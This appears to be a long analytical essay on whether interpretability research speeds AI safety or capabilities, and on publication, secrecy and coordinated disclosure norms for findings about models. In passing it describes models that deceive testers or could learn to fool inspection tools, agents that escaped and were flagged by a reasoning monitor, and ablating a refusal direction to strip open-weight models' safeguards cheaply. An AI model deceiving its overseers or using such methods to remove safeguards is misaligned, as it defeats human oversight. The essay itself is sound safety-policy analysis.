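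*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) measured the influence of interpretability and analysis on language processing research. Most of the 138 people surveyed thought that without this work, progress over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. About 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability and analysis, 28 did not draw heavily on any work in the field. But among outside papers that drew heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited works, over a third proposed new methods.

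These figures are only a rough guide to interpretability's influence. Mosbach and colleagues also counted studies that test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, which inflates the numbers. But their main collection came from two conferences and left out most research published as blog posts, including much of Anthropic's.

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, gives a reason beyond the past record to expect interpretability to do little harm. Borrowing from biosecurity, he argues that interpretability is more like improving ventilation than like making a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine. Better ventilation protects people without giving an attacker anything new. The vaccine research is certain to create a more dangerous virus, but the vaccine may fail or arrive too late.

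One reason to think interpretability advances safety more than capabilities is that safety researchers can act on a discovery immediately. If a tool reveals that a model is deceptive, the developer can switch the model off. An engineer who wants a more capable model has to turn what the tool reveals into an improvement and test it. Interpretability also works on models that already exist, including small ones, whereas some other safety plans depend on first building a more capable AI. Developers can use it during training, before a dangerous model reaches the public. Methods developed for one kind of network also often carry over to another.

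Hobbhahn's most important reason for thinking that interpretability helps safety more is that safety work depends more on understanding models than capabilities work does. An engineer working on capabilities can try a change and keep it if the model's score improves, without knowing why it worked. But a model that deceives its testers may also score well, so researchers have to look inside it to detect the deception.

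Later experience partly supports this argument. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, it immediately learned that a misalignment rate of 0% was too low, whereas the designers of H3 had to do much more engineering before the work on induction heads helped them. But understanding a model's internals is not always necessary for safety. OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning would have flagged the company's escaped agents without access to their activations.

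Hobbhahn concedes that the advantage varies. A detailed explanation of one phenomenon may have almost no advantage, and people sometimes learn enough to improve a system without learning why it improved. A commenter added that a future AI trained on the internet would know how any published tool works and might learn to manipulate it. Barez and colleagues share this concern and warn of an arms race in which better tools give models an incentive to become harder to inspect.

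Attackers have the advantage with open-weight models because they can ablate refusals with little compute, while a developer who wants a safeguard that is harder to remove may have to repeat pretraining. Hobbhahn's argument is about alignment versus capabilities, so it does not cover this kind of misuse.

### Whether the benefits rise together

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq does not find the lack of harm so far reassuring. Bushnaq imagines a tool that explains AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, so completely that a programmer could write out its method by hand without the neural network. Such a tool would probably lead to large capability gains, because someone who understands a method that well can also improve it. Bushnaq believes that alignment requires about this level of understanding, and that tools that fall far short of it are fairly safe to publish but don't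 help much with alignment. Bushnaq compares this understanding to quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both bombs and reactors.

Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan came to a similar conclusion in 2023. They thought interpretability's effects on capabilities were probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. The small number of capability gains might therefore mean only that interpretability was too far behind the best models to be useful for anything.

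Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, supports interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) and guesses that it was not yet close to major capability insights. But Soares expects that a field successful enough to matter would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

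A comment on that post suggests how this could happen. Engineers have mostly improved architectures by trying changes, which becomes more expensive as models grow, so companies may start looking to interpretability for ideas. The two-layer tests behind H3 were an early, small-scale example.

This argument undermines the inference that interpretability research will be harmless because it has been harmless so far. It doesn't establish that the research is bad on balance, because its effects on safety and capabilities can be proportional without being equal. If each advance speeds up safety by 4% and capabilities by 1%, both grow together but safety gains more. Hobbhahn could therefore consistently believe in both proportionality and a defender's advantage. Predicting that success will be dangerous requires a further claim, such as Soares's view that the capability gains will come first.

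Safety uses of interpretability have grown considerably since 2023. Anthropic audits its models with interpretability tools, and Google monitors Gemini with probes. There is no documented case over the same period of safety-motivated interpretability leading to a capability gain of similar importance. This is some evidence against the view that interpretability advances safety and capabilities in strict proportion, but companies have a reason to publicise safety results and keep capability gains to themselves.

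### More people and easier problems

A finding that could help both safety and capabilities will not necessarily help them equally. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), by Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, suggests that commercially oriented researchers vastly outnumber safety-oriented ones. The commercial researchers also tend to have easier problems. An engineer can train a model and see whether its score improves, while a safety researcher who seems to have removed deception from a model may only have hidden it. On this view, such a finding will mostly speed up capabilities, because more people are looking for ways to use it there and they can tell sooner whether a use works.

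Shovelain and Mckernon are especially worried about AI systems that interpret themselves. By 2023, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. A model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself faster than people could follow. AI agents now routinely do interpretability work, as in Anthropic's audits and Goodfire's Silico, though neither involves a model redesigning itself.

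Their main example of a past capability gain is weaker. In its Chinchilla paper, DeepMind worked out how model size and the amount of training data should grow together, and used the result to train a model that beat larger competitors. But the researchers compared the losses of many trained models and did not examine any model's internal computation. Chinchilla counts against interpretability only if "interpretability" includes everything people learn about neural networks.

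Interpretability can help safety more than capabilities even if safety's problems are harder, because the value of a finding depends on how much it adds to what each side could have done without it. If engineers already know many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a single workable method for detecting deceptive models could be very valuable if safety researchers have hardly any.

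### Little effect on either

Neel Nanda thought in 2023 that interpretability had done fairly little for safety or capabilities, mostly because researchers were not yet good at it. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding models makes them safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

Orgad and colleagues partly blame the field's incentives, since conferences accept new methods that nobody has shown to be useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Interpretability methods also often perform worse than prompting or fine-tuning in comparisons.

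If both effects are small, the main downside of interpretability research is that it keeps its researchers from other work. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment first estimate how much it would improve safety compared with using the same resources elsewhere. This view is more reliable as a description of past effects than as a forecast, because small effects so far don't rule out large ones later.

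In August 2025, Christopher Potts thought interpretability had clearly improved models, but he could not point to a comparable success in safety. His examples of improvements included state space models, register tokens, a 2013 image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus developed with the help of their visualisations, and better ways of representing token order, which helped models handle much longer texts.

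For safety, Potts used the example of GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its replies, and OpenAI found the causes through ordinary analysis and fixed them by changing the later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not examine weights or activations in finding or fixing the problem. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing for now, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

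Potts applied two different standards, though. He counted informal analysis of model behavior as interpretability in his list of improvements, but not the informal analysis that explained GPT-4o's sycophancy. Counting such analysis in both cases would make the sycophancy episode a success for safety, while excluding it in both would disqualify several of his improvements.

His verdict on safety is out of date even by the narrow standard, because Anthropic has since used both NLAs and steering to investigate its models. Persona vectors can also give the kind of early warning about sycophancy that was missing with GPT-4o. His reliance on behavioural tests still seems reasonable, since agents with an NLA usually failed to find a planted motive.

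### A simple model of the race

A small calculation helps show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that at the present pace, AI will reach some dangerous level of capability in five years. Interpretability speeds up safety work by a fraction s and capabilities work by a fraction c. The dangerous level then arrives after 5 / (1 + c) years. In each of those years, safety researchers do 1 + s times as much work as they do now, so the total before the deadline is

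safety work = 5 × (1 + s) / (1 + c)

measured in years of work at the present pace. Nobody has measured s or c, and the values in the table are illustrative.

| s | c | Years until the dangerous level | Safety work done by then | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 4.95 | 5.15 years' worth | +3.0% |
| 1% | 4% | 4.81 | 4.86 years' worth | −2.9% |
| 4% | 4% | 4.81 | 5.00 years' worth | 0% |

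In the first row, safety researchers gain about 54 days' worth of work, even though the dangerous level arrives 18 days sooner. In the second, they lose about 53 days' worth. In the third, the amount of safety work is unchanged, but everyone else has ten weeks less to prepare.

Another commenter on Soares's post was willing to accept a tradeoff in which widely used interpretability tools would put capabilities six months ahead after five years but let everyone look inside their models. Fitting 5.5 years of progress into five means c = 10%, so by the same formula, the tradeoff increases the amount of safety work only if the tools speed that work up by more than 10%.

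Field size affects both s and c. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities. A finding that adds as much to safety as 40 extra people would speeds up that field by 4%. If the same finding adds as much to capabilities as 200 extra people would, which is five times the benefit, it speeds up that field by only 1%. These are the values in the first row of the table. This is why some researchers think publishing favours the smaller field.

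Everyone can use a research finding at once, unlike a fixed amount of labour. If a tool makes each user 10% faster, the speed-ups to safety (s) and capabilities (c) depend on the share of each field that uses it, not on the size of the field. If 40% of safety researchers and 10% of capabilities researchers use it, s is 4% and c is 1%. If the shares are reversed, s is 1% and c is 4%.

A larger field also has more people who might discover a new use. If each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning a finding into an advance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

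safety: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

capabilities: 1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

If safety problems are harder, the gap is even wider. A large number of capabilities researchers could therefore make interpretability safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its benefits resemble extra staff or ideas that someone has to notice.

The formula leaves out much of what people disagree about. It treats all safety work as interchangeable, although one reliable way to detect deception could be worth more than years of routine testing, and some work can begin only when highly capable models exist. It assumes constant speed-ups, whereas Bushnaq and Soares worry about sudden large gains. More capable AI could do some of the safety research, which would make c less harmful. Interpretability may also draw people away from more useful safety work, in which case s could be negative. The formula also omits weakened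 safeguards, exposed private information and hidden control, which can all cause harm without any increase in capability.

### What the Safetywashing study measured

*Safetywashing* presents a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. The researchers used it on a wide range of benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread.
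2. With principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. Then they computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

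If no two models tie, the correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capabilities and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
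| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Accurate confidence in its own answers | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability, so a developer could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, not that the benchmark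 is good.

The study did not cover transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because transparency had no well-established benchmarks. Creating one would not settle the question. Suppose auditors scored models by how often they could find a planted motive in the activations. A low correlation between these scores and capabilities would mean that more capable models are not automatically easier to audit, but it would not show whether the research behind the audits had helped someone build a better model.

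Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test comes closer, because it measures both safety and general ability before and after researchers apply a method. Goodfire's use of feature rewards, for instance, reduced Gemma's hallucinations and hardly changed its other scores. But the test captures only direct effects. It would have shown no capability gain from the original study of induction heads, because the gain appeared later, in models that other people built.

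### Targeted and exploratory research

Some critics think the danger comes mainly from exploratory work. They argue that people who study transformers in general will find whatever is easiest to find, and that most of this will help capabilities, while research aimed at a model's values should mostly help alignment. Shovelain and Mckernon similarly consider it safer to study an AI's values than its plans, since a clear account of its plans could be used to make it a better planner. They also prefer explanations meant for humans to explanations that an AI could apply to itself.

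Hobbhahn argues almost the opposite, that general methods offer a clearer defender's advantage than the detailed study of one phenomenon. Supporters of exploratory research add that it can reveal problems nobody knew to target.

There are good examples both for and against limiting interpretability research to narrow safety topics. Induction heads came from an exploratory study, and they influenced the H3 architecture. NLAs are also a general method, but they gave Anthropic clues to problems it had no reason to look for. Targeted research has its own risks, since the refusal direction, the finding people most often misuse, came from studying a safety behaviour. Choosing narrow safety topics probably reduces the risk of speeding up capabilities, but it offers little protection against people who want to remove the safeguards under study.

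### Understandable models

A capability gain would be less worrying if people also understood the resulting models better. One commenter on Soares's post expected this, reasoning that advances based on interpretability should themselves be interpretable. Others replied that a system made of understandable parts can still be impossible to understand as a whole.

The evidence so far favours the reply. Barez and colleagues point out that Mamba, whose design was based partly on research into induction heads, raises questions that did not come up in studies of transformers, such as how its state stores information. In this case, interpretability research contributed to a design that existing interpretability methods were less suited to studying.

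Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that engineers can make the most advanced AI systems understandable before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim. Researchers have built small models designed to be easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero. According to Barez and colleagues, however, companies still rely on conventional architectures.

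They would have a reason to switch if understandable models also sold better. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so rules out some opaque models. If customers in such industries paid enough for explanations, commercial pressure would favour models that are easier to inspect. This is less likely the worse those models perform.

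### Who gets the gains

Capability gains may also matter less if they go to careful developers. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in business, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest more in the field themselves. He also argues that if democracies are one or two years ahead in AI, they could use part of that lead to make interpretability reliable before they build the most powerful systems. Faster progress by the right developer would then create time for safety. People who do not trust Anthropic or any other company to give up its lead will find this less convincing.

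A developer can keep such an advantage only while others lack the same knowledge. StreamingLLM soon became part of NVIDIA's software, and anyone could read how H3 worked. This is one reason Soares and others have proposed sharing some findings only within trusted groups. Shovelain and Mckernon consider the opposite risk, that cautious researchers leave the field and commercial ones continue without them. They suspect that these departures would make little difference to the field, and that the cautious researchers could do more good elsewhere.

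Published safety methods spread less easily than published ways to improve models. Any developer can use a new architecture in its own products. An auditing method usually requires access to weights and activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to the closed models that worry them most, as Orgad and colleagues note. The public benefits only if the developers run the audits themselves or give others access, as OpenAI plans to do with Goodfire and several other groups.

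## What to publish and when

Researchers who discover something about a model's internals have to decide whom to tell. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected the views of several alignment researchers, which ranged from publishing almost everything to sharing results only within a trusted community. The researchers disagreed mainly about findings that could help people build more capable models. Findings about weaknesses in existing models raise a different problem. Computer security has a long-established procedure for disclosing weaknesses, but it works poorly once a model's weights are public.

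### From open publication to secrecy

Neel Nanda would publish by default. Nanda thinks the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it, because a project whose results would do net harm was probably the wrong project. Nanda still thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve a model without improving anyone's understanding of models. Nanda considers less direct effects too hard to predict, and thinks newcomers worry about them far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce a real capability advance. Nanda sees a greater danger in a field where people gain status by raising benchmark scores.

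Stephen Casper also puts the choice of topic first but is more cautious. Casper thinks it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, because others may copy or misuse it. Anyone who does such work anyway should, in Casper's view, have no chance of profiting from the results.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers publish work widely if it has little potential to advance AI capabilities, and show work with high potential only to a few trusted people and organisations at first. Publication then happens in steps, each of which reaches more people and is hard to undo. Researchers do not fully control these steps. For example, Nanda's study of how small networks suddenly learn arithmetic spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

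Nate Soares would like a large community across several organisations whose members share results freely with one another, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He did not want to close the field immediately, because secrecy would slow its growth, but thought it would have to go private before it reached major capability insights. He also thought that people who want more secrecy should start with openly published capabilities research. Lucius Bushnaq adds that a closed community needs vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least promises made on trust, and that these should be in place before anyone urgently needs them.

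Conjecture, a London AI safety company, adopted a formal policy in 2022 for information that could speed up the development of human-level AI. Staff labelled every project secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with selected individuals, a private one only with selected groups, and a public one with anyone. In doubtful cases they asked the project's leader or a designated coordinator. Graduated circulation starts once there is a result, but Conjecture's labels also covered half-formed ideas. Such ideas can spread in conversation before anyone writes a paper.

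*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* compares powerful findings to the smallpox samples that secure laboratories kept after the disease was eradicated, which might be useful as long as they don't escape. The comparison makes containment look easier than it is, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

### What secrecy costs

How much secrecy hinders interpretability research depends partly on how the field advances. If it needs one decisive insight, a small group could find it and keep it private with little loss. A commenter on Soares's post expected progress to come from tools instead, and compared them to early cars and machine learning software libraries. These improved because thousands of people used them, complained and fixed small faults. If only one organisation uses a tool, far fewer people find and fix its faults.

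Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit people. A University of Melbourne academic pointed out that researchers in mathematics and computer science will publish something anyway, and that many would otherwise write papers that advance capabilities. Drawing them into interpretability might therefore help even if they choose dual-use topics.

James Payor answered this kind of argument by saying that publicity also attracts the wrong people. Payor admired Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired architectures such as Hyena. Payor preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. These would leave out independent researchers who are not yet known, and Payor had no good answer for them beyond a website limited to approved readers, with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities.

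Outsiders can also find mistakes in published work. The conversations used to train TalkTuner's probes were available, and without them Garg could not have shown that simple text classifiers matched the probes. Members of a closed community could check each other's work, but they would tend to share the same assumptions.

### What companies publish and hold back

The main interpretability teams have not adopted any of these proposals in full. They publish many methods but withhold most of what outsiders would need to apply them to the leading models.

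| Company | Examples of what it published in 2025 and 2026 | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Circuit tracer, natural language autoencoders for open models, findings from audits of Claude | Claude's weights and the tools trained on its activations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, the design and error rates of probes developed for Gemini | Gemini's weights |
| OpenAI | Small models with mostly zero weights, a report on accidentally grading written reasoning | Weights of its leading models |
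| Goodfire | Autoencoders for Llama and DeepSeek R1, its method for using probes as rewards | Features it considers harmful, and Silico, which it sells |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It treats interpretability as safety research and publishes much of it. This publication policy classifies research by its purpose, so it could not have stopped the study of induction heads from influencing H3.

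The companies withhold the material their competitors would most like to have, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do it for safety or for profit. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's method on an open model, but they cannot check what Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview.

Google DeepMind has become more secretive for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its approval process and introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers said they often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The company replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field. The reported rules were not specific to interpretability, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 eight months later. But a finding that improved Gemini would be the kind of result such rules cover.

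Conferences have less influence over what becomes public, partly because researchers have often posted a paper online before reviewers read it. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, has a checklist that covers possible harms and safeguards for releasing risky models or data, and reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review. ICML, another large conference, requires an impact statement but lets researchers use a standard sentence if they see nothing that needs special discussion. The checklist and the statement mainly prompt researchers to think about consequences.

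### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

A company that does not publish the means of checking its claims can let outsiders check them, but its agreement with them then determines what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The testing organisation METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

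In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would be its first "embedded" assessors, working inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has set out its conditions in detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The table compares Transluce's terms with the contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier.

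| | Contract excerpts, 2025 | Transluce's terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI has to approve it in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees | Transluce cannot publish them |
| Terms of the agreement | Confidential | Transluce can describe them |

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. It can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff.

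Apollo Research negotiated similar rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. According to Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

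Goodfire's interpretability researchers, by contrast, will use their company's own platform to examine OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work continues. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also passes on a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's approach about buying it. That is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to please OpenAI, because it might later sell itself or its services to OpenAI.

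The arrangement also leaves the capability problem largely unsolved. If Goodfire discovers why a training run is going badly, OpenAI can use the finding immediately, possibly to build a more capable model. Confidentiality keeps the finding from OpenAI's competitors and from safety researchers elsewhere, but not from OpenAI itself, which is one of the companies best able to use it to improve capabilities.

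Critics think the assessors will see too little. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

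In December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." The right to describe the limits publicly had already proved useful, since the complaint could have breached confidentiality under the 2025 contract terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, recommending continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

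### Lessons from computer security

OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before assessors reveal them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles it published in September give AI companies time to fix findings before publication. The idea comes from coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling flaws in software:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software.
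2. The maintainer develops a fix while the finder keeps the details confidential.
3. The maintainer releases the fix, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, so that others can check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

A deadline keeps the maintainer from delaying a fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. If the maintainer meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. OpenAI says its policy is also to report flaws it finds in other companies' software privately first, unless the details require otherwise.

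Telling the developer before publishing works well for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. If a researcher uses an open-weight model's activations to find text that gets past refusals, and the text also works on a closed model, the closed model's developer can block it for every user on the same day, without waiting for millions of people to update their software. Before publishing automatically generated jailbreaks of this kind in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues told the companies whose closed models they had attacked. OpenAI now has a reporting programme for safety and abuse risks that do not count as ordinary security flaws.

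With an open-weight model, the procedure fails at the third step. The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall or change copies that people have already downloaded. A fix for ordinary software protects the users who install it, but the person who would have to install the safer model may be the one who wants to exploit the weakness. Delaying publication, whether for 90 days or longer, would not fix that person's copy.

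A private warning can still help, because the developer can repair its next model before releasing the weights, and companies that host the current one can add filters. But it is often unclear whom to warn, because a weakness that comes from a common training method affects many developers' models. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to everyone affected. Such a system would spread warnings faster, but each additional recipient could leak them.

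### Three findings, three answers

Nanda's approach would favour publishing a general finding about attention, such as the discovery of induction heads, because it mainly improves people's understanding of models. Under graduated circulation, a few trusted readers would first look for uses in architecture design. Soares's closed community would keep it private only if it seemed likely to advance the most capable models.

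Publishing seems right here because designers of new architectures were already working on the same problem, and the finding also led to later interpretability research. But a researcher who has also worked out a better architecture could publish the explanation without the design.

When research exposes a weakness in released models, publishing the finding and releasing a tool that exploits it should be separate decisions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating a single direction removed refusals in 13 open-weight chat models. They acknowledged that their method made removing refusals slightly easier, since it cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because further training could already remove refusals.

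That was a good reason to publish the finding as a warning to developers, but a weaker reason to publish a program that automates the whole process or a set of modified models. Withholding those would have delayed attackers only briefly in this case, because a competent programmer could write the program from the paper's description, but defenders lose almost nothing when they are withheld. If a weakness also affects closed models, researchers should tell the developers of those models before publishing anything.

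The third case, a method that improves training, is the hardest. In 2023 Nanda expected that using interpretability to guide training would easily increase both capabilities and alignment, but still thought it was important to practise. Goodfire's use of probes as rewards is an early example. It hardly changed Gemma's other abilities, so the published version gave competitors little help in making models more capable overall. Publication also let others examine whether training on probes makes them unreliable as safety checks.

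The answer would change if the same method let developers train leading models with, say, a third of the computing power. The capability gain would then be large, immediate and available to every developer, while the safety gain would depend on how each one used the method. Graduated circulation makes the most sense here. The discoverers could publish evidence about side effects and safety failures, and give the full recipe only to people who need it to check those claims. A company would have commercial reasons to keep the recipe secret anyway. Persuading it to share the evidence about failures would be harder.

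### Who decides, and what they can know

In practice, the employer usually decides what researchers publish. A company researcher needs permission, and the managers who grant it may benefit from advertising a safety result or keeping a capability gain secret. At a university, a student and a supervisor can often decide on their own. The trusted readers in Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme provide a second opinion, but the researchers choose them. Readers with no financial or career interest in the result would be better placed to object. Casper sets the same condition for doing risky work at all.

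Nobody can reliably foresee the consequences of publishing a finding. Bushnaq doubts that researchers can tell in advance which insights will help alignment more than capabilities, and expects the answer to become clear only years later. When Anthropic published its main study of induction heads in March 2022, a careful reader could have seen that in-context learning mattered for capabilities. It would have been much harder to predict that the finding would become a test for state space models, as it did only nine months later with H3.

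Past experience is also an unreliable guide. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publications to account for most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

Before publishing a method, researchers can measure whether it already improves general benchmarks, estimate how much work it would take to turn it into a product, and ask whether an attacker could use it without special skill. They can also find out how many other groups are working on the same question, which largely determines what a delay would achieve.

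Suppose researchers plan to withhold a finding for D months, and other groups would take T months on average to find and publish it, with the same chance every month. The average delay they achieve is then

delay = T × (1 − e^(−D/T))

| Average time until others publish it | Delay from withholding it for 6 months | Delay from withholding it for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 3.0 months |
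| 12 months | 4.7 months | 10.4 months |
| 48 months | 5.6 months | 18.9 months |

If others are close behind, keeping a finding secret for two years instead of six months gains less than two weeks. A long delay achieves much more for a finding that nobody else is likely to make soon, but such findings are hard to recognise.

Researchers can reach similar ideas at nearly the same time, as happened with attention sinks. In July 2023, the programmer Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax so that attention heads could do nothing. In September, the papers on register tokens and StreamingLLM appeared within a day of each other, each proposing a fix for a closely related problem. Withholding any one of these would hardly have kept the underlying idea from the public.

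The formula assumes that whoever finds the result next will publish it. If a company uses it privately instead, the first group's decision not to publish keeps the finding from safety researchers and smaller developers but not from a leading competitor. Delay also postpones the finding's safety uses. Delay is therefore most valuable when someone needs the time for a specific task, such as blocking an attack on a hosted model or strengthening an open-weight model's safeguards before its release.
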